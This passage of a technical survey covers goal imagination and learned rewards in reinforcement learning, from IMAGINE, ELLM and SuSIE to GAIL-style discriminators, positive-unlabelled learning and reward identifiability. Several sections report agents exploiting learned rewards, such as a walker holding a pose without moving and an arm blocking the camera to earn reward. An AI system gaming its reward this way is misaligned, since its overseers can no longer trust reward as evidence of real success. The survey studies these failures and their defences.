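Playground has 256 achievable goals, and the partner never described 64 of them. The agent succeeded 95% of the time on the goals the partner described. On the other 64, it succeeded 76% of the time with imagination and 51% without, averaged over ten runs. Most of this gain probably came from the 44 goals that involve growing plants, because the agent already did well on most of the other kinds without imagination. Eight of the remaining goals involve flowers, and the agent could not imagine these because it had never encountered the word "flower".

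The agent's word-swapping rule produced 136 new sentences, of which 56 (41%) were achievable, although Colas and colleagues give the figure as 45%. The rest were impossible or, like "go bottom top", meaningless. Removing all these useless goals did not improve generalisation much, even though they outnumbered the useful ones. But when the researchers added a random string of words for every useless goal, the agent no longer did significantly better on new goals than an agent that did not imagine goals.

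The researchers measured exploration by counting how often the agent did something a person would recognise as purposeful. Imagination significantly raised this count for the 64 undescribed goals. It also led the agent to carry food and water to furniture, which the researchers counted as exploration even though it achieves nothing. An agent that imagined only achievable goals showed no increase for furniture. The count therefore reflects how many things an agent tries as well as how much it learns to do.

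This approach depends on the reward function understanding sentences it has never seen. A separate test measured this with the F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives and has a maximum of 1. The reward function scored 0.98 on described goals but only 0.64 on undescribed ones. The policy's design also mattered. Imagination did not raise success on undescribed goals when a single network processed the whole scene at once instead of each object separately (15% with imagination, 17% without).

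Colas and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training several reward functions and discarding any imagined goal on which the functions disagree, because they have little basis for agreeing on a meaningless sentence. They also found that when the partner described only the first 10% of episodes, agents with imagination still generalised better than agents without imagination that received descriptions throughout.

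### Turning an instruction into an imagined image

A robot that follows instructions has to connect the words with what its camera sees. *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (Kanu, Dessalene et al., 2020) does this by adding a second policy to RIG. The method, IFIG, first trains a VAE and a policy that can reach any point in the VAE's latent space. The second policy takes an instruction, such as "move the green puck north of the blue puck", together with the latent vector of the current image, and produces a latent goal. The first policy tries to reach this goal, and the second then produces another, until the arrangement is complete or time runs out. A person can inspect each goal by decoding it into an image.

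The two policies learn from different rewards. Latent distance scores the policy that reaches goals, as in RIG, but the simulator scores the policy that proposes them. Its reward is

R = −(sum of each object's distance from its correct position).

If one puck is 3 cm from its correct position and another is 4 cm away, the reward is −7 in centimetres. The agent never sees these positions, but someone has to program which positions satisfy each instruction. IFIG therefore learns to carry out instructions but still needs a hand-written reward.

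Kanu and colleagues trained a simulated arm on 15 instructions for a puck and a landmark, and on 22 instructions for two pucks. An attempt succeeded if the objects ended within 2.5 cm of their correct positions.

| Agent | Puck and landmark | Two pucks |
|---|---|---|
| Images, no imagined goals | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| True positions, no imagined goals | 7.3% | 31.3% |
| True positions as goals | 8.1% | 19.5% |
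| IFIG | 18.3% | 32.2% |

Imagined goals clearly helped the agents that worked from images. But with two pucks, IFIG's lead over the agent that knew the true positions and set no goals was smaller than the variation between training runs. Even the best agent failed about two thirds of the time. Kanu and colleagues attribute these failures to the policy that reaches the goals, which seemed to be the bottleneck. The agents were also trained on the same instructions used for the reported results, so the results don't show whether IFIG could imagine the right goal for a new instruction.

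### Goals proposed by a language model

IMAGINE started with no knowledge of language or the world, so it had to learn by practice that lamps don't grow. A pretrained language model has usually picked up such facts from text. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) used such a model to propose goals in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They gave the agent 260 possible actions, including absurd ones such as drinking a skeleton, so that common sense would help.

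In a method called ELLM, a program describes the scene and the player's possessions in words, and Codex, a language model that OpenAI released in 2021, suggests what to do next. To help decide whether the agent has followed a suggestion, a smaller language model converts the suggestion and a description of the agent's latest action into vectors. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way. If the similarity is above a threshold, the agent receives it as a reward. Otherwise, the agent gets nothing.

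The agent unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode, compared with fewer than three for agents rewarded only for novelty. An agent that received exact rewards for a list of valid goals unlocked nine.

#### Useless suggestions

The researchers sorted Codex's suggestions into four kinds, and did the same for the goals that earned the agent a reward:

| Kind of goal | Suggested | Rewarded |
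|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable ("chop tree") | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the situation ("make crafting table" without wood) | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense ("mine grass") | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in the game ("place lava") | 5.0% | 0% |

The agent never earned a reward for the impossible goals, because it could not achieve them. It could still earn rewards for pointless ones, such as attacking a plant, because an action counted as done if the agent attempted it in front of the right object. As a result, goals against common sense made up a larger share of the rewards than of the suggestions.

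Some of the common sense came from the researchers, whose prompt included examples of six of the ten kinds of sensible action for which the agent earned rewards. When they tried a prompt with only two example goals and more detailed instructions, the share of sensible suggestions fell from 64.9% to 34.1%, but the agent explored about as well as before.

This seems to conflict with IMAGINE's results, where the advantage on new goals disappeared when there were too many useless ones. The difference is probably because IMAGINE devotes a whole episode to each goal it chooses, whereas ELLM rewards the agent for achieving any goal on the current list, so an impossible suggestion does little harm.

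Failing to suggest a goal can do more harm than suggesting a bad one. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the player needs to mine stone. Du and colleagues warn that an agent may never learn a skill if nothing suggests it. But they found that larger language models made considerably better suggestions, so newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

ELLM normally removes goals that the agent has already achieved in the same episode. The paper reports that without this filter, the agent repeated a few easy goals and stopped exploring widely.

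#### Mistakes in judging success

In most of these experiments, the description of the agent's action came directly from the game and was always correct. A robot would need a model to describe its camera images. To find out how much this difference matters, Du and colleagues trained such a model on 847 descriptions written by people and 900 artificial ones.

On average, the resulting reward missed 11% of the goals the agent had achieved. It missed every case of chopping grass, because people had described the result (collecting a sapling) rather than the action. It also produced many false positives, especially for goals that shared a word, so an agent that chopped a tree usually also earned the reward for chopping grass. Exploration suffered but remained fairly good, perhaps because the agent still had to do something useful to earn most of these mistaken rewards.

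#### When the proposer also sets the standard

In a second experiment, a simulated robot had to put away misplaced household objects. The researchers asked another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, whether each object belonged in each possible place, and rewarded the robot for following the model's answers. The simulator checked where the objects were, and the language model alone determined which places were right.

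If the model wrongly labels the sink as a suitable place for a lamp, the robot earns a reward for putting it there, and nothing in its training corrects the mistake. The researchers could measure such errors because people had already voted on where the objects belonged. The model correctly labelled at least 87% of the wrong places in each of four rooms, but its accuracy on the right places ranged from 50% to 87.5%. The robot did much better in the two rooms where the model was more accurate on the right places. Some of the disagreements between the model and the voters were matters of taste, such as whether a vase belongs on the living-room table.

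RIG has a similar weakness. It uses the same VAE to imagine goals and to measure closeness to them, so if the VAE's latent vectors omit the puck, both the goals and the measure omit it too. Using a separate model to judge success helps only if that model doesn't make the same mistakes as the one proposing goals.

### Choosing goals by learning progress

An agent with thousands of possible goals can waste most of its time on those it has already mastered or can never achieve. Colas and colleagues suggested choosing imagined goals by learning progress, which is how much the agent's performance on a goal is changing. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) estimates learning progress for a large set of goals written in language, but it only chooses among existing goals and doesn't invent new ones.

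MAGELLAN trains a copy of the agent's language model to predict the agent's chance of success, C(g), at each goal g. It also keeps older versions of this predictor and compares their estimates with the current one:

learning progress = |C_now(g) − C_before(g)|.

If the estimate for a goal rises from 0.2 to 0.5, its learning progress is 0.3. Learning progress is zero for a goal the agent has mastered and for one at which it always fails. It is also 0.3 if the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.6, so the agent returns to skills it is forgetting. The agent chooses goals in proportion to their learning progress, but picks some at random to discover new ones. Because the language model represents similar sentences in similar ways, practising one goal also updates the estimates for related goals.

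Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text-based world where the agent grasps objects and grows plants and animals. Each goal combines an instruction with a set of objects, and 80% of the 25,000 training goals were impossible. For example, the agent can't grow a lion without water for the plants it has to grow first. Only 0.1% of the goals involved growing a carnivore. The environment determined whether the agent had succeeded.

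After 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method to reach 90% success on every category of achievable goal without help from an expert. Choosing goals at random and tracking progress on each goal separately both failed to do so. A method that used expert-defined categories learned faster because all the impossible goals were in one category, which it could easily avoid.

On new goals, MAGELLAN's predictions differed from the agent's actual success rate by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 when progress was tracked goal by goal. The error rose to 0.30 for goals involving carnivores, some of which MAGELLAN wrongly classified as impossible. Gaven and colleagues used a small language model in a simple, controlled world, and they advise against applying their findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

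Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity and Metacognition*, present MAGELLAN, which selects goals, as a complement to IMAGINE, which invents them. Combining the two could keep an agent from spending much time trying to grow lamps, but it would not rule out harmful goals. A robot makes as much learning progress by getting better at breaking plates as by getting better at stacking them. Crafter's rules happened to make "place lava" impossible, but no such rules would stop a robot from breaking plates in a real kitchen. Du and colleagues warn that a language model's social biases could also become part of the reward. They mention earlier work that used a language model to classify states as safe or unsafe, but they did not add such a filter to ELLM.

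### Drawing the next subgoal

A short instruction may leave out details a robot needs. "Put the pepper in the bowl" doesn't specify how to hold the pepper, and neither does a photograph of the finished task. In *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models*, Black, Nakamoto and colleagues (2023) instead had an image generator draw the next stage of the task.

The SuSIE method starts with InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images according to written instructions. The researchers trained it further on 45,000 labelled robot recordings and about 75,000 videos of people handling objects, so that it could take a frame and an instruction and generate a frame from slightly later in the video. A separate policy, which is not given the instruction, learned from robot recordings how to reach such frames.

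SuSIE generates a subgoal image, runs the policy for a fixed number of steps, and then generates the next subgoal from the new camera image. It does not check whether the robot reached the previous subgoal, but each new subgoal image starts from the actual scene.

The researchers tested SuSIE on nine tasks with a real robot arm, across three scenes. One scene was familiar from the training data. Another had a new background and a slippery toy pepper that was hard to grasp, and the third had an unfamiliar table and several new objects. The table gives average success rates.

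| Method | Familiar scene | Pepper scene | New table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 63% | 20% | 18% |
| RT-2-X | 43% | 0% | 75% |
| Photograph of the finished task | 83% | 5% | 78% |
| Generated video (UniPi) | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| SuSIE | 87% | 50% | 88% |

RT-2-X is a much larger model than SuSIE and was trained on more than ten times as much robot data. SuSIE even beat a similar policy that received a real photograph of the finished task. That policy rarely grasped the pepper, whereas SuSIE's subgoals showed the gripper in a suitable position along the way. In CALVIN, a simulated test with chains of five instructions, SuSIE completed the whole chain 26% of the time, compared with 6% for the best alternative.

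#### Errors in generated pictures

A generated picture can show the wrong task. The policy receives only the picture, so if the generator draws the pepper in a pot when the user asked for a bowl, the robot will try to put the pepper in the pot. Black and colleagues found that a generator without InstructPix2Pix's pretraining often misinterpreted the instruction, produced distorted images or failed to change the scene.

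A generator fine-tuned on both robot recordings and videos of people invented background objects or misread unfamiliar tasks less often than one fine-tuned only on robot recordings. Adding the videos of people raised the robot's success rate from 30% to 50% in the pepper scene and from 80% to 88% on the new table. The effect was smaller than the difference in picture quality suggested, because background errors mostly did not affect the policy.

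The generator can also draw a correct goal image that the policy cannot reach, because it learns which later frames appear in the recordings, not what this particular policy can do. The researchers partly allowed for this by training the policy to reach frames slightly further ahead than those the generator normally draws.

Videos are harder to generate because each frame has to follow physically from the one before. Black and colleagues attribute UniPi's failures to frames that were inconsistent with one another, which caused errors in the program that turned them into actions. The original UniPi used models that were not public, so Black and colleagues had to build their own version, and their results are weak evidence about the better video generators of the time.

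Before the robot acts, *GHIL-Glue* (2024) filters out subgoal images that don't make progress towards the instruction. It also alters the training images so that both the filter and the policy become less sensitive to visual flaws in generated images. Together, these changes improved performance by more than the sum of their separate effects. However, the filter is learned, so it can still let through a convincing image of the wrong result.

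Another way to avoid such flaws is to specify subgoals without generating images. *GHOST* (2026) uses images from several depth-sensing cameras to predict where the robot's gripper should be next in three-dimensional space, then marks this position on a heatmap for the policy. Such a subgoal can't contain an imaginary bowl or a distorted pepper, but it also doesn't show what should have happened to the real objects.

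## Keeping the induced reward accurate while the agent improves

A model that generates subgoals usually stays fixed while the robot works. GAIL, VICE and AGILE instead keep training a discriminator alongside the policy, so the reward changes as the agent improves. In its basic form, this training labels every example a success and every state the agent visits a failure. The failure labels are nearly always right at first, because an untrained agent rarely finishes the task, but they become wrong more often as the agent learns.

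Dropping the label would cause the opposite problem, because the discriminator learns to reject an exploit only if the exploited states appear among the failures. The training program can't distinguish a new exploit from a new success, since the agent visits both often and the discriminator scores both highly. Reducing false negatives (correct states that earn no reward) therefore risks adding false positives (wrong states that earn reward), and vice versa.

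### When correct work counts as failure

Suppose there are ten correct ways to lay out an L, and the examples show them equally often, so each has a share of 0.1. The agent has learned to build one of them, and this layout makes up 30% of the states it visits. With equal amounts of both kinds of data, the best possible discriminator gives the layout

D = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25.

When the layout made up only 1% of the agent's states, D was 0.91. GAIL's reward for it has therefore fallen from 2.40 to 0.29, and AGILE's reward, which requires D to be above 0.5, has fallen from 1 to 0, even though the L is as correct as it was before.

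The other nine layouts still score close to 1, so the agent now scores higher by abandoning the one it has mastered. This pressure is intentional in GAIL, because the aim is to match the expert's whole distribution. In a task where any L will do, the mastered layout's low score is a false negative. Varying the layouts doesn't fully solve the problem either. An agent that spent all its time in correct layouts, divided evenly among the ten, would still get only 0.5 for each, which is not above AGILE's threshold.

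### Discarding the highest-scoring states

Bahdanau and colleagues expected this problem to make AGILE's discriminator less accurate as the policy improved, which would then make the policy worse. They therefore rank a batch of the agent's recent states by D, discard the highest-ranked as probable successes, and use only the remaining share, ρ, as failures. If 30% of the states are correct layouts and these rank highest, setting ρ to 25% discards all of them, along with failures that make up another 45% of the batch.

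Half of each training batch should consist of examples and half of failures. With a batch size of B, the program has to draw N agent states such that

ρN = B/2, so N = B/(2ρ).

AGILE's batch size B was 256, so with ρ at 25% the program draws B/(2ρ) = 512 states, discards 384 and keeps 128. The paper's pseudocode uses B/(2(1 − ρ)) instead, which would draw about 171 states and keep only 43, although half a batch should remain according to the next line. The two formulas agree only when ρ is 50%.

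On the spatial-relations task, a ρ of 25% gave the best results, and performance stayed stable through 500 million training steps. With larger values, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to decay after 100 to 200 million steps. The reward model's accuracy followed the same pattern, peaking at 99.5% with ρ at 25%. In preliminary experiments without any discarding, the model couldn't learn the reward properly.

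However, the recorded errors don't quite match the explanation. False negatives stayed below 3%, while false positives increased when ρ was too large. The conflicting labels may have made the model worse at distinguishing correct states from nearly correct ones, which would hurt the policy without producing many false negatives.

A fixed ρ also can't suit every stage of training. If an agent finishes early and spends 90% of its time in correct states, discarding the 75 highest-scoring states out of every 100 leaves 15 successes and 10 failures, so more than half of the supposed failures are successes. But a small ρ also discards wrong states with high scores, so the discriminator doesn't learn to reject them. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that too small a value removes the most informative failures, and they recommend tuning ρ for each task.

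### Treating the agent's states as unlabelled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that the agent's states should be left unlabeled. They treat these states as a mixture of successes and failures, and use the examples to work out what the failures alone would contribute to the loss.

Let η be the share of successes among the agent's states. Write L₁ for the average of −log D, the loss when the label is "success", and L₀ for the average of −log(1 − D), the loss when the label is "failure". If a person had sorted the agent's states, the discriminator could minimise

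η · L₁(successes) + (1 − η) · L₀(failures).

Nobody has sorted them, but the average over all the agent's states is a weighted average of the two groups:

L₀(agent) = η · L₀(successes) + (1 − η) · L₀(failures).

If the examples are representative of the agent's successes, they can stand in for them. Rearranging gives

(1 − η) · L₀(failures) = L₀(agent) − η · L₀(examples).

Every term on the right can be computed from the available data. Substituting it into the first formula gives the loss

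η · L₁(examples) + L₀(agent) − η · L₀(examples).

The last term cancels the penalty for giving high scores to the agent's successes. It also creates a loophole. A network that memorises the examples can push D towards 1 on them, which makes L₀(examples) enormous and the total loss hugely negative. But the last two terms together estimate the loss on failures, which can't be negative. Xu and Denil therefore use a correction that Ryuichi Kiryo and colleagues published in 2017:

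η · L₁(examples) + max(−β, L₀(agent) − η · L₀(examples)).

Here β is a small tolerance, which they set to zero when learning from demonstrations. Their paper also gives the formula for GAIL, but with the expert's and the agent's data swapped inside the maximum, so the general form above is the one to use.

The ten layouts show why the limit matters. Take η as 0.3 and compare two discriminators that both give 0.01 to every failure. The accurate one gives 0.99 to all ten layouts. The biased one gives 0.25 to the layout the agent builds and 0.99 to the other nine. Training favours whichever has the lower loss:

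| Loss | Accurate discriminator | Biased discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L₁(examples) + L₀(agent) | 1.40 | 0.24 |
| Positive-unlabelled, no limit | 0.01 | −1.11 |
| Positive-unlabelled, with limit | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Only the last loss favours the accurate discriminator. The version without a limit fails because it assumes that the agent's successes are distributed like the examples, with 3% of its states in each layout, but the agent builds one layout 30% of the time.

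The method also needs a value for η, which nobody knows and which should rise as the agent improves. Xu and Denil kept it fixed during each run and searched for the best value, choosing 0.25 for a walking task, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. On the lifting task, the discriminator classified everything as failure when η was low and everything as success when it was high. At 0.5, it classified both unseen demonstrations and known failures correctly. They found that the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations, so a practitioner has to repeat the search for each new task.

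#### Walking, lifting and stacking

Xu and Denil tested the method on a two-legged walker and on a simulated robot arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack a red block on a blue one. They used 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. The discriminator received only camera images and the policy the true positions, which made it easier to attribute differences to the reward.

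All the methods came close to the expert on the walker. On the lifting task, GAIL learned nothing unless the researchers randomly altered the discriminator's images during training, for example by cropping them or changing their brightness. Even then, the positive-unlabelled version learned much faster and finished higher, close to the expert. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The positive-unlabelled version did much better than GAIL, though it did not reach the best possible performance.

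To see what had gone wrong, the researchers tested both discriminators on held-out demonstrations of lifting. GAIL's discriminator kept classifying the training demonstrations as successes but rejected more and more of the held-out ones, even though an expert had produced both sets. The positive-unlabelled discriminator accepted every demonstration in both sets. It also accepted more of the agent's states as the policy improved, ending near 50%. That figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because setting η to 0.5 already assumes that share.

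### Exploits of a reward learned from labelled states

Some practitioners have states with numerical scores instead of demonstrations. They can train a network to predict the score and use its predictions as the reward. False positives are the main danger here, as with any reward model that stays fixed while the agent practises. Xu and Denil trained such networks on scored recordings from every stage of an expert's training, from random movement to mastery, and found an exploit in each of their three tasks:

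- The walker held a walking pose without moving.
- In the lifting task, the arm dropped the object but continued to earn a high reward, because the gripper was outside the camera's view.
- In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

To fix this, they train a discriminator to recognise states where the score predictor is reliable. The scored states are the positive examples, and the agent's states are unlabelled. The agent gets the predicted reward if the discriminator's output is above 0.5 and no reward otherwise. In the stacking exploit, this cut off the reward as the arm began to hide the objects.

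With this filter, the agent did about as well on the lifting task as one trained on the true reward, and also learned to stack. Another defence, taking the lowest prediction from several networks, helped the walker at first but then failed, because none of the networks was reliable in the states the walker had reached.

On the lifting task, a filter that treated all the agent's states as failures made the reward much too low, while using no filter made it much too high. A filter based on positive-unlabelled learning gave the smallest errors, again with η at 0.5. This filter can still reject a good state that looks unlike anything in the scored recordings, so an agent that finds a new way to do the task may get no reward for it.

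### Limiting what the discriminator can use

Wrong labels also affect which features the discriminator relies on. Once the agent behaves like the expert, only irrelevant differences remain, such as the lighting or the position of an unused block. A discriminator that relies on these gives low scores to everything the agent does, so the agent cannot improve its reward.

#### Less information overall

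*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) limits how much information about a state reaches the discriminator's decision. An encoder turns the state into a list of numbers with random noise, as in a variational autoencoder, and the discriminator classifies only this noisy version. The KL divergence of the encoder's output distribution from a standard normal gives an upper bound on how much information gets through. Telling two equally common sources apart with certainty takes one bit, so a limit below that prevents perfect separation. The paper sets the limit at 0.5.

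They add the KL divergence to the discriminator's loss with a weight w, which they adjust after each update:

w ← max(0, w + step size · (KL − limit)).

The weight rises when more information gets through than the limit allows and falls when less does. A fixed weight worked less well. If it was too small, the method performed like GAIL, and if it was large, the agent learned quickly at first but ended up worse.

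In the main test, a simulated humanoid had to copy human movements, each from a single recording. The table gives the average joint-angle error in radians. The gradient penalty discourages the discriminator from changing its output sharply between similar inputs.

| Reward | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL, gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
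| Bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Bottleneck, gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-written reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck reduced GAIL's error by half or more on every movement except running, where there was little room for improvement. It was also the only method that learned to run from a video, which contains many more irrelevant details that a discriminator could rely on.

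Peng and colleagues also added the bottleneck to AIRL and retrained agents on the learned reward in a mirrored maze. In a maze with two internal walls, the bottleneck raised the return from −0.2 to 74.0, and adding a gradient penalty raised it to 156.5. The expert's return was 153.2. In a simpler maze, the gradient penalty alone did as well as the bottleneck.

#### Only the relevant information

A bottleneck limits how much information the discriminator uses, whether or not that information concerns the task. If the expert's gripper is dark and the agent's is light, a discriminator needs very little information to tell them apart. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) warn in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* that strong general regularisation can make this problem worse when the irrelevant feature is easier to learn than the relevant one.

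Researchers demonstrated the problem by adding two unused blocks to a task where a simulated arm had to lift a red one. GAIL's discriminator memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations, which let it identify the demonstrations perfectly. The agent couldn't choose where the blocks started, so it couldn't raise its low scores. When the researchers started the agent's practice episodes from the positions in the demonstrations, a version of GAIL performed much better.

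The TRAIL method uses the first ten frames of each demonstration and each agent episode. Little or no work on the task has happened by then, so a discriminator can tell the demonstration frames from the agent frames only by irrelevant features. Whenever it classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training reverses its objective on them, which pushes it to stop relying on those features. Researchers don't have to list the irrelevant features in advance.

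TRAIL adds a second measure against wrong labels. It ends a practice episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. The agent then spends little time in finished states, so few successes get labelled as failures. Ending episodes early serves the same purpose as AGILE's discarding, but it keeps successes from being recorded in the first place.

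On the lifting task without extra blocks, early stopping was enough, and GAIL with early stopping scored about 165 out of a possible 200, compared with 155 for TRAIL. With the extra blocks, it scored about 30 and TRAIL about 180. TRAIL still needed random alterations to its images and scored only about 10 without them. TRAIL also reached the expert's level on three harder tasks, including one where the arm had to insert a block.

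To use the method, a practitioner must find frames that differ only in irrelevant ways. Early frames show differences in the blocks' starting positions or the gripper's colour, but not irrelevant differences that appear later, such as a shadow that falls across the table only when the expert finishes. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that suitable frames may be difficult or impossible to find for some tasks.

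### Asking a person about high-scoring states

None of these methods can determine whether a high-scoring state is a success or an exploit, but a person can often tell by looking at it. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), the robot periodically shows its user an image and asks whether the task is done. The method then adds the image to the classifier's training data, labeled as a success or a failure according to the user's answer.

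Labelling every state would take far too long, so Singh and colleagues ask a person only about the highest-scoring state since the last question. If the classifier gives 0.5 to an image of a book beside a shelf and 0.98 to one of a book lying on top of it, the person sees the second image. A "no" removes an exploit that the policy was likely to pursue, and a "yes" adds a success example. Singh and colleagues found that a common alternative, asking about the states where the classifier is least certain, didn't work well because it aims for accuracy everywhere, whereas the policy exploits only states that score highly.

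The researchers combined these questions with a version of VICE that learns from stored experience. Real robots learned from camera images to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over an object and place a book on a shelf. Each task took one to four hours of practice and 25 to 75 questions. A run produced tens of thousands of states, and the person labelled only about one in a thousand.

This approach mainly corrects false positives. If the classifier gives a low score to an unusual but correct arrangement, the robot won't ask about it while other states score higher. The person also judges only what the camera shows, so when the view is blocked, they have to notice that the object is missing to answer "no".

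### Which remedies still help

Recent tests give little support for adding regularisation by default. In 2025, Chirra and colleagues, whose search produced DAIL's reward formula, compared several general regularisation methods on three miniature video games. Weight decay keeps the network's weights small, an entropy bonus discourages confident outputs, and spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can amplify its input. Scores are averages, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert.

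| Discriminator regularisation | GAIL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

On average across games, GAIL did best without regularisation and DAIL did best with weight decay, but the effects varied widely between games. The gradient penalty improved GAIL's score on Breakout and Space Invaders but cut it from 1.18 to 0.52 on Asterix. Weight decay helped on Asterix and hurt on the other two.

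These results don't rule out regularisation for robots. The games have simple images with few irrelevant details to memorise, and the researchers took the strength of each method from an earlier study instead of tuning it. The AGILE paper reports that limiting the size of the discriminator's weights was crucial. The 2025 comparison also didn't test whether AGILE's discarding, positive-unlabelled learning, the information bottleneck or questions to a person still help.

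*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) studies theoretically whether penalties on the reward make adversarial imitation converge faster. Its results assume a fixed penalty and limits on the complexity of the functions involved. In *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025), the policy also learns directly from the expert's actions, so it quickly starts to act like the expert. The discriminator then gets few examples of bad actions and may overfit. The method therefore adds random noise of varying strength to the agent's actions before the discriminator classifies them, so that some of the actions treated as failures are real failures again.

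### Telling the two errors apart during training

The learned reward alone doesn't show which error is occurring. It can fall because the discriminator has started rejecting correct work or has detected an exploit, and it can rise because the agent has improved or found a new exploit. A practitioner therefore needs evidence from outside the training loop, such as held-out demonstrations and a small sample of the agent's states judged by a person.

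| What to check | Sign of false negatives | Sign of false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen demonstrations | Scores fall while training demonstrations stay near 1 | Usually no sign |
| Agent states that a person judges correct | Low scores | Usually no sign |
| The agent's highest-scoring states | Usually no sign | A person judges many of them wrong |
| Learned reward and judged success over time | Reward falls while success holds steady or rises | Reward rises while success stalls or falls |

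Unseen demonstrations reveal memorisation well. In the test with extra blocks, GAIL's scores for the training demonstrations approached 1, while its scores for 25 unseen ones fell below 0.5. TRAIL's scores for the two sets stayed close together. But unseen demonstrations can miss errors that come from wrong labels alone. In the ten-layout example, nine of the ten still score close to 1, so the average stays high even though the agent's own work scores 0.25. Scoring some of the agent's confirmed successes would reveal the problem.

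A fixed collection of failures has a similar gap. On the lifting task, both GAIL and the positive-unlabelled method rejected nearly all the known failures, but recordings made before an exploit appeared can't show whether the discriminator rejects it. The highest-scoring states therefore have to come from recent practice, and the person should also check that the camera shows the objects the task depends on.

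If the reward fluctuates and neither pattern is clear, a practitioner can stop updating the policy and continue to train the discriminator. The behaviour is then constant, so any change in its score comes from the discriminator. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) reports such a test on an adversarial method for imitating movement. The rewards varied widely even though the policy was fixed.

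## Testing whether the learned reward is the intended one

A learned reward can fit every example and still specify the wrong task. Suppose every success example shows a robot's gripper touching a red block on the left, with a blue block on the right. The person who took the pictures meant "touch the red block", but "touch the block on the left" fits them equally well.

More pictures of this kind don't help. Each new picture multiplies the odds between the two rules by the ratio of its probabilities under them. Both rules predict these pictures perfectly, so if the odds start at 1 to 1, they are still 1 to 1 after ten thousand pictures. A single picture of the gripper touching a red block on the right rules out "left" if the picture is labelled correctly. If there is a 5% chance that it is mislabelled, the odds against "left" become 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1, and a second such picture makes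 them 361 to 1.

Two other rules also fit the original pictures, and the table shows which scenes separate all four:

| Block touched | Intended label | Red | Left | Red and left | Red or left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, on the left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red, on the right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue, on the left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue, on the right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The picture of a red block on the right is still consistent with the rule "red or left". To exclude that rule, the learner needs a picture of a blue block on the left that somebody has labelled as a failure. An agent that practises in varied scenes could produce this failure itself. But if no example shows a red block on the right, basic adversarial training will also label the agent's correct touches there as failures, and the discriminator will learn "red and left".

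### What behaviour can reveal about a reward

Demonstrations have the same weakness. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that what an unlimited number of demonstrations would reveal about the reward depends on how the demonstrator chooses actions.

An optimal demonstrator always takes a best action, which shows what is best but not how much better it is than the alternatives. If someone always touches the red block, touching the blue one could be nearly as good or disastrous. Demonstrations barely constrain the reward in states the demonstrator never enters. The reward could give 100 points for smashing plates in the kitchen, as long as it subtracted enough points for entering the kitchen that the demonstrator would still stay out. A robot following this reward would behave well if it started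 in the hall but smash plates if it started in the kitchen.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to

exp(β · A(s, a)),

where A is the advantage of the action under optimal behaviour and β measures how consistent the demonstrator is. With β at 1, an action 2 points worse than the best one is 0.14 times as likely. The frequencies of the mistakes therefore show how much each choice matters.

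Even so, two kinds of ambiguity remain. One is potential-based shaping, and the other comes from moving reward between the possible outcomes of the same action. Suppose a dropped block is equally likely to land upright or on its side. One reward function gives 1 for either outcome, and another gives 2 for landing upright and 0 for landing on its side. Both average 1, so no behaviour in this environment can distinguish them. If a new floor makes the block land upright 90% of the time, the first still averages 1 but the second averages 1.8.

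This ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, because both rewards rank all policies in the same order, but it can be serious when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that if new dynamics alter what an action does in some state, then for any chosen number, some reward fits the original behaviour perfectly and gives that action an average value equal to that number in the new environment. The proof relies on rewards that can depend on the next state, so it doesn't contradict AIRL's transfer guarantee for state-only rewards.

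Other evidence can reduce the ambiguity, such as a person's judgment of which of two short recordings is better. A judge who errs more often when the two are close reveals more than one who never errs, because the error rate shows how large the difference is. This works only if the judge makes each comparison many times and errs exactly as the formula assumes. Combining two sources always helps if each resolves an ambiguity that the other doesn't, but within one environment most sources leave similar ambiguities. The paper therefore suggests collecting data from several environments, as the red block on the right does on a small scale.

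### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

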